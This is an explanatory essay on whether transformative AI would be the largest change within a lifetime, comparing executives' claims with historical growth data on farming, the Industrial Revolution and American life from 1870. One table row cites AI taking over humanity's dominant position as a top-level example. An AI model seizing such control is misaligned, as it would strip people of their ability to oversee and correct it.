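# Transformative AI as the largest change within a lifetime

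## What the claim says and how change within a lifetime can be measured

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many researchers, executives and writers expect such AI within decades, and some of them think it will change the world more than anything else people alive today will see. Others expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and computers did, and to matter about as much. The two groups disagree partly about what AI will be able to do and how fast firms and governments will adopt it, and partly about history, because judging whether a change is the largest in a lifetime requires some idea of how much the world changed in other lifetimes.

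### The claim as people make it

Max Roser, the economist who founded the statistics website Our World in Data, has made the claim cautiously and without attaching a probability. In *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, published there in December 2022, he wrote that it is plausible that AI with human-like abilities is "the central invention that could arrive in our, or our children’s, lifetimes".

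Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that AI is the "biggest platform shift of our lifetimes" (Telangana Today, *AI biggest platform shift of our lifetimes*, 2026). In the software business, a platform is the base on which companies build their products. These have been the personal computer, then the web, then the smartphone. Taken literally, Pichai's statement ranks AI above those platforms but does not compare it with electricity, antibiotics or war. He made a much stronger claim in 2020, when he said that AI is "more profound than fire or electricity". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) open *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* with that remark and later ask what it could mean.

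Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, told The Guardian in 2025 that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster", a line that Crouse (2025) repeats in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*. In June 2026 the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported nearly the same formula from a conversation with him, this time about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. On the podcast 20VC he explained the speed as "unfolding over a decade instead of a century", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He therefore means that the whole process would take a tenth of the time, which for a change ten times as large would make the change per year a hundred times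 as great. If "10 times faster" instead meant ten times the change per year, the process would take as long as the Industrial Revolution did.

In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, an essay posted on his website on 26 August under the label "An epochal shift", Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates (2026) asks for a plan to make the good outweigh the bad. He expects the transition to be "one of the most turbulent times in human history" even if things go well. *Guest essay*, an abridged repost, gives two reasons why commentators underestimate AI. Today's models still make mistakes, which Gates thinks researchers are fixing quickly, and people compare AI with past innovations, none of which could "think and move like a human". His example is the American shift from farm work to office work, which took several generations and created new jobs that needed human thought, whereas AI can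 substitute for the thought itself. The Free Press Journal's *Bill Gates Warns 'AI Transition Will Be One Of History's Most Turbulent Periods'* reports that he estimates roughly a decade for the AI disruption.

Gates has not always put it so strongly. In 2023 he wrote that he was as excited about AI as he had been about the personal computer and the internet, as Hindustan Times' *Three Takeaways From Bill Gates’s 5,784-Word Warning on AI* recalls. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, addressed to the incoming United States Congress, he now calls that comparison "totally misleading" and describes AI as unlike any other tool humans have invented. His letter of January 2026 makes his broadest claim, that AI will change society more than anything else humans have created, as Pringle (2026) reported in *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*. That claim is stronger than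 "one of the most turbulent times", which leaves room for equals, because it ranks AI above every other human creation, including farming and the steam engine.

Pichai and Hassabis lead businesses that sell AI, and Gates made his fortune at Microsoft, which also sells it, so there is reason to treat their claims with caution. A more basic problem is that the four men are not all claiming the same thing.

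### Three claims of different strength

It helps to separate three claims and give them names.

1. The *personal claim*: AI will be the largest change that people alive today see in their lives.
2. The *record claim*: AI will bring more change within one life than people of the past ever saw within theirs.
3. The *total claim*: the whole effect of AI, however long it takes, will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

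Each is usually harder to satisfy than the one above it, but satisfying one doesn't determine whether the others are satisfied. Two imagined people serve as examples here, a child born in 2021, who turns 80 in 2101, and an adult born in 1986, who turns 80 in 2066. For each of them, lifetime change is the difference between the world of their childhood and the world of their old age. The age of 80 is used for convenience; Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) points out that many children born now will live well into the 22nd century even if life expectancy stops rising.

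Suppose first that AI turns out somewhat more important than the internet, and that nothing else major happens before 2101. At 80, the child will be right to say that AI was the largest change of her life, so the personal claim would be true. The record claim could still be false, because a person born in 1895 may well have seen the world change more. That person was 8 when the Wright brothers first flew, in 1903, and 74 when astronauts walked on the moon.

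Suppose AI brings half as much change as the Industrial Revolution did, all of it between 2035 and 2065. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date the revolution in Britain from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century and treat the growth it started as still going on, so nobody lived through all of it. Half of that change within thirty years could still be more than any one person in the past saw. AI would then have brought the largest change within a lifetime, even though its total effect was only half the revolution's.

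The implication fails in the other direction too. If AI remade civilization over three centuries, its total effect might exceed that of the Industrial Revolution even though each generation noticed only moderate change. The two people of 1986 and 2021 might then remember something else as the biggest event of their lives. Even a record-setting change from AI could be only the second largest in those lives if a large nuclear war happened in the same decades.

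The personal claim also has a different threshold for each of the two. The adult, born in 1986, was a child when the web arrived, so AI has to outdo the internet to be the largest change of his life. The child has always had the internet, so it counts as background. She also has more time. The adult turns 40 in 2026 and by this estimate has 40 years left, while the child has 75. A transition in the 2070s would make the claim true of her but come too late for him.

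Pichai's remark about platforms is the personal claim restricted to one industry. Roser presents the personal claim as a possibility. Elsewhere in the same essay he puts transformative AI on the scale of farming and industry, which is close to the total claim, though he doesn't say AI would exceed them. Hassabis, taken literally, makes all three claims. Gates does too, if his January letter is read together with his view that the upheaval will take about a decade.

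### What "transformative AI" means

The term "transformative AI" got its present meaning in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. In explaining why it funded work on AI, the foundation defined the term as AI that would set off a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or "more significant". The definition is based on AI's effect on the world rather than its abilities, so it avoids the question of whether a machine thinks as people do. Roser finds this useful because comparisons with the human mind can mislead. For example, an image generator in 2022 could paint any scene in seconds and still give a horse five legs. He also notes that AI might transform the world without ever matching the full range of human abilities, while AI that did match them would certainly transform it.

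Open Philanthropy used "transformative AI" to mean a change on the scale of the first industrial revolution, but readers kept taking it to mean something smaller. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blames the popularity of talk about a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. The numbering is misleading because it places AI after a second and a third industrial revolution, which were much smaller events than the first by Muehlhauser's historical measures. The Black Death and the two world wars were also much smaller by those measures.

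In 2016 the foundation put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, but Muehlhauser adds that it did not expect the world to have felt the full effect by then. It thought there was a decent chance that the effect would be more or less "locked in". A person can live to see a transition become unavoidable and die before most of it happens. Transformative AI in the 2016 sense could therefore exist in 2036, and the personal claim could still be false for everyone now in middle age.

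Roser notes that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a long report on AI timelines, defines transformative AI as software that brings the growth of gross world product to 20–30% a year. This definition is the easiest to check, but it is also narrower, because changes in who holds power or in whether humans are safe may not show up in economic output.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat vague. Dafoe's, for example, refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and they reasonably ask how much change counts as radical. Their own proposal starts from practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity qualifies, since trying to do without it now would probably kill a great many people. They then divide such change into three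 levels according to how broad and how extreme it is.

- *Narrowly transformative AI* irreversibly changes one domain. The historical parallel is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- *Transformative AI*, in their usage, reaches most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity as one sign of it. The parallels are electricity and the internal combustion engine.
- *Radically transformative AI* is extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being themselves, or to reverse trends that people had thought permanent, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

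"The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence" uses "radically transformative" for what Open Philanthropy called "transformative" in 2016, and reserves plain "transformative" for change on the scale of that brought by electricity. Two people can therefore agree that AI will be transformative but mean changes one level apart on the paper's scale. Open Philanthropy's sense is more common in forecasting.

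They also observe that no single technology has clearly reached the top level. Historians disagree about whether the steam engine did. Clusters of technologies have reached it, perhaps together with other changes in society. They respond that AI is arguably a cluster too, because it is an underlying method that yields language processing, computer vision and robot learning. That is fair, but the comparison is still a little uneven, because the Industrial Revolution is a period and includes everything that happened in it.

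### What a measurement has to settle

Suppose everyone accepted the definitions. People could still disagree about how much a given life changed, because the answer depends on what they count.

Total change and the speed of change differ most in the distant past. Roser estimates that 2.4 million years separate the first stone tools from the control of fire, and that several thousand years separate farming, writing and the wheel from one another. These inventions altered everything that came after them, but they changed little within a single lifetime, since the tools that people learned as children were still the central ones when they grew old. It has become common only in recent generations for technologies that were unimaginable in a person's youth to be ordinary in their old age. The personal and record claims are about change per lifetime, while the total claim is about the sum of all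 change, so a large total is not evidence of a fast rate.

The amount of change a person sees in a lifetime also depends on where they live. In his New Delhi speech, *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, Pichai (2026) recalled passing through Visakhapatnam by train as a student, when it was a quiet coastal city, and said that Google is now establishing an AI hub there. Someone who grew up in that city has seen a different amount of change from someone of the same age in California, and much of the difference comes from India adopting things that already existed elsewhere. A world average combines these two experiences, while figures for one leading country show what new technology adds but leave out what most people experienced.

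The size of a change also depends on what is measured. Income is the usual choice because economists have long data series for it, but health, daily routine and power can each change independently. For this reason, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot war-making capacity next to world output. The atomic bomb changed relations between great powers but left daily routine much as it was. An AI system that did most office work might raise income considerably and change daily routine even more, since work organizes the day. A system that gave a government total surveillance might increase that government's power without affecting income.

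A large change can also be good or bad. Roser lists the vaccine that ended smallpox and the nuclear bomb as products of the same acceleration, and Gates writes that AI will be "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". A catastrophe caused by AI would satisfy the personal claim as fully as a cure for cancer would. Averages can also hide less severe harm to individuals. In Gates's example, a bot replaces an accounting worker. Income per person may rise that year even if the worker's income falls to zero.

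Comparing childhood with old age also ignores what happens in between. If a war destroys a city and its people rebuild it, little trace of the war may remain eighty years later, even though it was the main event of many lives. Gates predicts turbulence along the way, so a comparison of 1986 with 2066 could miss most of what he has in mind.

### A scale for ranking technologies

Because there are so many dimensions to consider, some writers prefer a single overall judgement. In his book *On the Edge* (2024), the statistician Nate Silver proposed the Technological Richter Scale, which runs from 1, an idea that goes nowhere, to 10. Only the upper levels matter for comparisons with AI.

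| Level | What it takes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A leading invention of its decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, with disruption throughout society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time, which changed the course of history for good | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press and, Silver argues, nuclear weapons |
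| 10 | The start of a new epoch, which alters the fate of the planet as well as that of humanity | AI taking over the dominant position that humans now hold |

The name comes from the earthquake scale, on which each whole step means ten times the measured shaking. Silver's levels are one informed person's judgement rather than measurements, and a reader could argue for moving electricity up or the wheel down. The scale is still useful because it makes people be specific. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as the internet and someone who expects it to matter as much as the invention of farming can say that they are one level apart. Researchers have since asked panels of forecasters where AI belongs on the scale.

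The scale measures total effect, not speed. Agriculture is a 9 although it took thousands of years to spread, and electricity is an 8 although one person could live through much of its arrival. A 9 that takes three centuries may feel smaller to someone living through it than an 8 that takes thirty years. Silver's levels are therefore relevant to the claim about total effect, but they help with the other two claims only when a forecast includes dates.

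### The arithmetic of growth

For income there is an exact way to join speed and total. If income grows by a constant fraction *g* each year for *T* years, then

final income = starting income × (1 + *g*)^*T*.

If income per head grows at a steady 2% a year, a round figure that people often use for rich economies, it doubles every 35 years and rises about 4.9-fold over an 80-year life (1.02^80). Economists begin to speak of explosive growth at 30% a year. At that rate, income doubles every two years and eight months, rises about 13.8-fold in ten years (1.30^10), and takes six years to make the 4.9-fold gain of an ordinary lifetime.

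The formula also quantifies Hassabis's "ten times faster". A century of 2% growth multiplies income by about 7.2. To fit that into a decade, income must grow by about 22% a year, which falls inside Cotra's range of 20–30% (hers is for total output, so population growth accounts for a small part of it). "Ten times bigger" has no obvious unit. If it means ten times the multiplier, or 72-fold growth in a decade, income must grow by about 53% a year. If it means ten successive rounds of 7.2-fold growth, income would reach several hundred million times today's level, which nobody seems to intend. The phrase can convey magnitude in conversation, but it cannot serve as a forecast until someone specifies what is multiplied by ten.

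For the two reference people, the date of such a decade matters as much as its speed. With growth of 2% a year except for one decade at 30%, both see income per person rise about 55-fold between birth and age 80 if that decade falls in the 2040s. If it falls in the 2070s, the child still sees a 55-fold rise, but the adult, who turns 80 in 2066, sees only the 4.9-fold rise that comes from steady 2% growth.

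## Farming and the Industrial Revolution

Transformative AI is measured against two earlier transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Each changed nearly everything about how people lived, but so slowly that most people who lived through it saw only a small part of the change.

### How fast farming spread

People in the Fertile Crescent, an arc of land from the Jordan valley to western Iran, were growing crops by about 9000 BC. People in China, Mexico, the Andes and several other regions took up farming independently. Wild wheat and barley took a thousand years or more to become domesticated plants that depend on farmers to sow them. Farming reached Greece by about 6500 BC and Britain around 4000 BC. In the early 1970s the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza plotted the dates of early farming sites across Europe and found that farming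 advanced about one kilometre a year on average, or about 80 kilometres in an 80-year lifetime.

At any given time, most people lived well ahead of the farming frontier or well behind it, and they died in much the same world they were born into. But a forager whose valley lay in its path could, within a few decades, see strangers arrive with seed and animals, clear the woodland and settle the best land. The average change per lifetime was tiny, but a small number of people probably saw their way of life end.

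Population figures give a rough idea of the average pace of change. DeLong (1998), drawing on estimates by the economist Michael Kremer, puts the world's population at about 4 million in 10000 BC and 170 million in the year 1. That is a 42-fold increase, but it took 10,000 years, so the average growth rate was less than 0.04% a year, or 3% over 80 years. At that rate, a village of 200 people would have gained six people in 80 years.

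It isn't clear that early farmers were better off than foragers. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. After this correction, the early farmers were nearly 4 centimetres shorter than the foragers who came before them, which suggests worse food or more disease in childhood. Signs of disease in skeletons are hard to interpret, because a long illness marks bones only if the person survives long enough for the bones to react. A damaged skeleton can therefore belong to someone tougher than a neighbour who died quickly and left unmarked bones. Height partly avoids this problem, and the height results agree with most of the older studies of teeth and bones.

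Inequality probably rose too. In a 2017 paper, Timothy Kohler and colleagues used house sizes at about sixty archaeological sites as a stand-in for wealth and calculated a Gini coefficient for each site. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same, towards 1, when one household has everything. The typical value was 0.17 for foragers, 0.27 for small-scale gardeners and 0.35 for full farming societies. House size doesn't capture wealth in herds, land or slaves, so the true gap may have been wider. The rise took millennia, so few people can have noticed it.

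### Why more food became more people

Farming produces far more food per hectare than foraging, but it did not make farmers rich. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, explained why in 1798. Suppose a village of 100 people adopts a better plough that raises its output by 10%.

1. At first the same 100 people share 10% more food, so each of them is 10% better off.
2. Better-fed families marry earlier and lose fewer children, so the population grows.
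3. The village has no more land than before. Each extra pair of hands works a smaller plot or poorer soil and adds less than the average worker does, so output per person falls.
4. Growth stops when income is back at the level where births only just replace deaths.

How many people the village ends up with depends on how steeply income falls as the land fills up. A simple assumption is that

income per person = *A* / √*N*,

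where *A* stands for the level of technology and *N* for the number of people. With *A* up by 10%, income returns to its old level when *N* has risen by 21%, because 1.1² = 1.21. The village ends with 121 people who are as poor as the first 100 were.

The gain could still last for most of a lifetime. At 0.5% a year, the population would take 38 years to grow from 100 to 121, and longer in practice because growth slows as income falls. The person who introduced the plough might die believing that life had improved for good, and her grandchildren would lose the gain. A fall in population can also raise incomes. After the Black Death killed a large part of England's population, the survivors had more land each, and the Maddison Project, an international group of scholars who reconstruct historical incomes, estimates that English output per person rose by about 40% between 1348 and 1400. Average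 incomes that look flat over thousands of years can therefore include both good and bad lifetimes.

The formula also implies that population growth cancels a rise in technology when *N* grows at twice the rate of *A*. If technology improves by 0.17% a year, population growth of 0.34% cancels the gain, and pre-industrial populations could easily grow that fast. If technology improves by 2.1% a year, population would have to grow by 4.2% a year. Human populations don't grow that fast for long, so incomes have to rise.

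### Technical progress that flat incomes hide

Those two rates come from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who disputes the common story that nothing much happened before 1800. He criticizes a line by the economist Steven Landsburg, who wrote in 2007 that modern humans emerged about 100,000 years ago and that for the next 99,800 years or so "nothing happened". The computer scientist Boaz Barak repeated the line in a 2025 essay on AI and economics. DeLong's *The False Calm Before Steam* quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias's reply that flat income per person reflects Malthusian population dynamics, not a lack of technological progress. On this view, human abilities grew steadily, but the growth raised the population instead of income per person.

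DeLong turns the reply into an index by multiplying average world income per person by the square root of world population, which is the formula above solved for *A*. If the index doubles, the world's resources could support the same number of people at twice the income. He admits that the square root is a compromise. An exponent of 0 on population would give income per person, and an exponent of 1 would give total world output. He can defend a value between them, but not exactly one half. The right-hand column below converts his growth rates into the change over an 80-year life.

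| Period | Growth of DeLong's index per year | Growth over 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8000–3000 BC | 0.005% | 0.4% |
| 3000–1000 BC | 0.030% | 2.4% |
| 1000 BC–AD 150 | 0.060% | 4.9% |
| 800–1500 | 0.056% | 4.6% |
| 1500–1770 | 0.17% | 15% |
| 1770–1870 | 0.33% | 30% |
| After 1870 | 2.1% | about 430% |

DeLong also gives 0.45% a year for the period just before 1870, which would make the gain over a lifetime 43%. The index rises about 16-fold between 8000 BC and 1870, so Landsburg's "nothing" is wrong as a statement about technology. It rises another 27-fold by 2024.

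The historian Ian Morris's estimates of how much energy people captured per day in food, fuel and materials give the objection some independent support. *Social Development* (Morris 2010) sets a floor of 4,000 kilocalories per person after the last Ice Age and estimates 20,000 by 1000 BC in the most developed part of the West, a fivefold rise while incomes supposedly didn't move. Morris cites houses as evidence, comparing the substantial homes at Ur in Mesopotamia around 1500 BC with the very simple ones at 'Ain Mallaha, in what is now Israel, around 12,000 BC. However, the comparison follows the leading region, and a peasant far from Ur may have gained little.

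But I find it hard to see how the objection helps anyone argue that a lot changed within a lifetime before 1500.

Even on DeLong's index, a person born in 3000 BC would have seen technology improve by about 2% by the age of 80. He says growth became visible within a lifetime only after 1500, and then barely. But he adds that small changes in productivity affected how societies were run more before 1500 than they do now, and that his index leaves out luxuries, culture and the means by which some people dominate others. Peasants would have noticed an empire starting to tax their village more than any new plough.

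### Muehlhauser's six measures

Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* attempts a broader measurement of that revolution. He listed the aspects of human well-being that seemed most basic to him and looked for data on each from 1000 BC to 2000 AD. He dated the revolution in Britain to roughly 1760–1830, and treated everything before 1760 as pre-industrial and everything after 1800 as post-industrial.

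Muehlhauser found six usable measures. Life expectancy and extreme poverty come from compilations by Max Roser and colleagues, and income comes from DeLong. Energy capture and a score for war-making capacity come from Morris. Muehlhauser uses the war-making score as a proxy for technological power in general, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs across the world can also fly passengers across it. The share of people living in democracies comes from Polity IV, a dataset that scores governments from 1800 onwards.

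| Measure | Before 1760 | By 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 25–30 years | About 36 years above the earlier high |
| World income per person (1990 dollars) | 90–200 | 6,539 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Nearly everyone | A minority |
| Energy capture per person per day, leading Western region | 20,000–32,000 kcal | 230,000 kcal |
| War-making score, leading Western region | 0.03–0.35 | 250 |
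| Share of people living in a democracy | Close to zero | Far higher, after a steep rise |

All six curves bend sharply upwards shortly after 1800, and nothing else since 1000 BC changed them nearly as much. The fall of Rome and the deadliest wars and plagues hardly show. Muehlhauser thinks the agricultural revolution is the most likely to have matched the industrial one, but it happened before the period he covers and there is too little data. He notes that the world gained 36 years of life expectancy, whereas a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years in the United States.

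The evidence for the flat part of the chart is weaker than the evidence for the steep part. Muehlhauser drew slowly rising lines for life expectancy and poverty before 1800 because historians have only a general range for life expectancy in that period and no global estimates of poverty before 1820. The democracy curve is zero before 1800 because the Polity IV data start in that year. He says real data would show downward spikes in life expectancy after disasters such as the Black Death. Still, pre-industrial life expectancy probably varied by about five years, and a gain seven times as large would stand out against almost any plausible fluctuations.

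Muehlhauser found no long-run data on happiness or on social ties such as trust, friendship and community. This matters because industrialization may have improved health and income while doing less for happiness, or while weakening communities. He also tried to estimate the share of people who were enslaved, which he considers perhaps the best measure of political freedom, but gave up. He assumes that the Industrial Revolution caused the upturn, and says that this assumption is "quite plausibly wrong".

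Morris's figures help to show when the change happened. In the leading Western region, energy capture rose from 38,000 kilocalories per person per day in 1800 to 92,000 in 1900 and 230,000 in 2000. That is about a 2.4-fold increase in the 19th century and a 2.5-fold increase in the 20th, so on this measure a long life in either century saw roughly a doubling. Coal accounted for most of the 19th-century increase, as fossil fuels went from 7,000 kilocalories a day to 41,000. War-making scores rose much faster, from 0.5 in 1800 to 5 in 1900 and 250 in 2000, which is tenfold in the 19th century and fiftyfold in the 20th. Morris calls the fiftyfold figure a guesstimate, thinks a hundredfold would be just as plausible, and in one passage writes "twentyfold". All three are larger than the tenfold rise he gives for the 19th century, although he allows that this could have been twentyfold as well.

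### When world income rose

DeLong's income series has the same shape as the war-making scores. World income per person stayed between $90 and $200 (in 1990 prices) until 1800, then rose to $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. It grew about 3.4-fold in the 19th century and 9.6-fold in the 20th.

Nobody measured the early values of GDP per capita. For the years before 1820, one of the methods in *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present* (DeLong, 1998) assumes a constant relationship between income and population growth and works backwards from population. That is close to assuming the Malthusian mechanism, so the flat line is not separate evidence for it. Even so, What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two series of this length that came near best practice, DeLong's and the Maddison Project's.

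The Maddison Project's database now holds close to 2,800 estimates for the years before 1820, up from 158 in the original, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024). Scholars inferred many of these from wages and the size of towns, because no country had official statistics covering all of GDP before 1900. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that world GDP per capita rose 13.7-fold between 1820 and 2020. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden's *GDP per capita since 1820* (2014) had found a tenfold rise up to 2010. Part of the difference comes from how researchers convert prices between countries and periods. Bolt later tested several methods and concluded that Maddison's 1990 prices still give the most plausible results for the distant past.

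DeLong's series rises about 33-fold from 1800 to 2000, more than twice as much as the Maddison Project's over a similar period, mainly because he makes a roughly fourfold allowance for new kinds of goods. He follows the economist William Nordhaus, who argued that price indices miss most of the value of things like electric light. Some allowance is reasonable, since even the richest person in 1800 could not buy antibiotics, but its size is a judgement, and anyone who quotes DeLong's figures is relying on it.

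The timing is the same in both series. In Angus Maddison's, world income per person rose 2.3-fold in the 93 years from 1820 to 1913 and 5.0-fold in the 95 years from 1913 to 2008. A table on the website of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, appears to restate DeLong's steeper series in different prices, so it isn't independent evidence, but it gives figures for more dates. It puts world income per person at 850 dollars in 1900 and 4,640 in 1975, a 5.5-fold rise. In the 75 years from 1800 to 1875, income rose only about 2.3-fold, if it grew steadily between the dates with estimates. The largest change in world average income within a lifetime therefore came after 1900, when the Industrial Revolution in the narrow sense had been over for at least two generations.

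World averages also hide the people whose incomes barely changed. Maddison estimates that between 1870 and 1950, the span of a long life, average income rose by 16% in India and fell by 15% in China. Historians dispute his Asian figures, though mostly those for earlier centuries. Bolt and colleagues found that the richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as wealthy in 1950. Much of humanity experienced the Industrial Revolution through foreign goods, steamships and armies.

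### A Briton born in 1760

Someone born in Britain in 1760 was best placed to see the Industrial Revolution itself. This person was 9 when James Watt patented his improved steam engine, turned 70 in the year the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, and would have turned 80 in 1840. Few lives might seem to have contained more change.

Estimates of national income suggest that the average Briton's income grew slowly during the early Industrial Revolution. In 1992 the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley restated their estimates of British growth, which put the increase in total output at about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.4% from 1780 to 1801 and 1.9% from 1801 to 1831. Most of this came from population growth. Output per person hardly grew in the first period and grew by about 0.4% and 0.5% a year in the other two. At those rates, the average Briton was about a quarter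 richer in 1831 than in 1760. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole had estimated in the 1960s that total output grew by about 3% a year after 1801. Crafts and Harley got a lower figure largely because they gave less weight to cotton, which grew very fast but was a small part of the economy. Most people still worked in farming, building, domestic service and trades that machines had not yet changed.

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson replied in the same year that national averages were the wrong place to look for a revolution, because it transformed particular regions and the work of women and children long before it changed the national figures much. That seems right about people's experience, since a weaver in Lancashire and a shepherd in Wales lived through those seventy years very differently. But it doesn't make the average wrong, and the Maddison Project's figures are only somewhat higher. They put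 British income per person at $2,879 in 1766 and $4,332 in 1850, in 2011 prices, which implies a rise of about 45% between 1760 and 1840.

Even a 45% rise in income was remarkable by earlier standards, because England's population more than doubled during those years. In earlier periods, such growth should have made people poorer. DeLong's formula implies that technology had to more than double to produce both the larger population and the higher income. But a person living through it would have noticed the crowding at least as much as the extra income.

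Many workers didn't get the extra income. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. He named this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Most of the gain went to profits. In Allen's account, the new machines raised the demand for capital, and the owners reinvested their profits until there was enough capital for wages to catch up. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Our Briton, who began work around 1775, would have spent nearly a whole working life in the period when wages lagged.

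Historians have long disputed the pause, and they disagree mostly about prices. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1983 that workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein rebuilt the cost-of-living index in 1998 and found a gain of less than 15% from the 1780s to the 1850s. Gregory Clark published a more optimistic series in 2005, and Allen compared it with Feinstein's and sided mostly with Feinstein. The answer depends on details such as how much rent a labourer paid and how much of his budget went on bread, and the records of these are patchy. Even if the optimists are right, most of the improvement came after 1815, when someone born in 1760 was already 55.

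A new machine could be the largest economic change in the lives of farm labourers in the south and east of England while having little effect on national income. Threshing, the beating of grain from its husks, had been their main winter work. From the late 18th century, farmers bought threshing machines that needed far fewer workers. Between 1830 and 1832, labourers across the countryside smashed machines, burned hayricks and sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary leader, Captain Swing.

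Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested in 2020 whether the machines caused the riots. They located threshing machines from newspaper advertisements for farm sales and equipment, and matched them by parish with records of nearly 3,000 incidents. Riots were about twice as common in parishes with machines as in those without. But farmers may have bought machines in places that were restless for other reasons, such as high wages or bad relations with workers, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Heavy soils suit wheat, the crop for which the machines worked best, so parishes with more heavy soil had more reason to adopt them, however restless their labourers were. These parishes also had more riots. The machines' effect was weaker where labourers could find other jobs nearby and stronger where the enclosure of common land had already made them poor.

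The method works only if heavy soil affected rioting solely through the machines. That may not be true, because wheat districts employed people more seasonally than pasture did and their workers might have been angrier every winter. The machines also caused less rioting where displaced workers could find other work. That result is harder to explain away and is probably more useful.

### Ten industrial revolutions at ten times the speed

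These figures allow a test of Hassabis's remark that AI will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. The result depends on the definition of the Industrial Revolution, which could mean Britain during the life of someone born in 1760 or the whole change in world income since. The table treats "ten times faster" as a tenth of the time and "ten times bigger" as ten times the percentage gain.

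| Yardstick | Size of the change | Same change, ten times faster | Ten times the gain, ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1760–1840 | 1.45-fold in 80 years | 4.8% a year for 8 years | 24% a year for 8 years |
| World, 1820–2020 (Maddison Project) | 13.7-fold in 200 years | 14% a year for 20 years | 27% a year for 20 years |
| World, 1800–2000 (DeLong) | About 33-fold in 200 years | 19% a year for 20 years | 33% a year for 20 years |

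On the British yardstick, the same gain in a tenth of the time would require growth of only 4.8% a year for eight years. That would be astonishing in a rich country today, but several poorer countries have grown faster for longer by adopting methods from abroad. On the world yardsticks, the same gain in a tenth of the time would require growth that no large economy has sustained. The final column varies less. Ten times the gain in a tenth of the time would require growth of between 24% and 33% a year, depending on the yardstick, which is close to the 30% threshold for explosive growth. The resulting incomes would still differ greatly, since eight years at 24% would make people about 5.5 times as rich, while twenty years at 27% would make them about 128 times as rich.

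The two people born in 1986 and 2021 could both live through the whole of either version if it began in the 2040s, whereas nobody could live through all of the original Industrial Revolution. But AI could set a record for change in world average income within a lifetime with far less change than ten industrial revolutions. In DeLong's series, income grew by about 2.3% a year over the 20th century, or 6.1-fold per 80 years. If growth averages slightly more than that until 2101, the child born in 2021 will have seen a larger rise than the average person did in the 20th century, and most of those years could look quite ordinary.

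## Electricity, running water and engines, 1870 to 1970

World income rose fastest after 1900. For most of the 20th century the United States was the frontier economy, so it had to grow by finding new technology because there was no more advanced economy to copy. An American born in 1890 grew up with horses and oil lamps and, by age 80 in 1970, lived with jet travel and television. The claim that transformative AI would be the largest change within a lifetime depends largely on whether AI can change one person's life more than the technology of 1890 to 1970 did.

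Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has made the best-known case that this period was exceptional. His book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) covers a "special century" from 1870 to 1970, when, according to The New York Review of Books' summary, living standards rose faster than at any time before or since. Gordon had already made his core argument in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), where he argued that a cluster of great inventions between 1870 and 1900 changed daily life over the next hundred years, and that most of these changes could happen only once.

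### What the inventions replaced

An ordinary American home in 1870, as Gordon describes it, was dark, smoky and mostly unheated. People used candles and oil lamps for light, many still cooked over an open hearth, and they took warm bricks to bed. Windows had no screens, so in summer flies moved between the animals outside and the dinner table. The worst inconvenience was water, which someone, usually the housewife, had to carry in by the bucket and carry out again when it was dirty. A survey from the 1880s found that the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, or nearly 200 pounds a day. City streets were full of horses, and each dropped 20 to 50 pounds of manure daily.

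Electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water with indoor toilets did the most to end these conditions. The number of municipal waterworks grew tenfold between 1870 and 1900, and most city homes got running water between 1890 and 1930. Cars spread even faster. The country had about 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900 and nearly 27 million in 1929, or almost nine for every ten households. By 1926, 93% of Iowa's farmers owned a car.

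| In American homes | Around 1900 | 1940 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric light | 3% | 79% | Nearly all |
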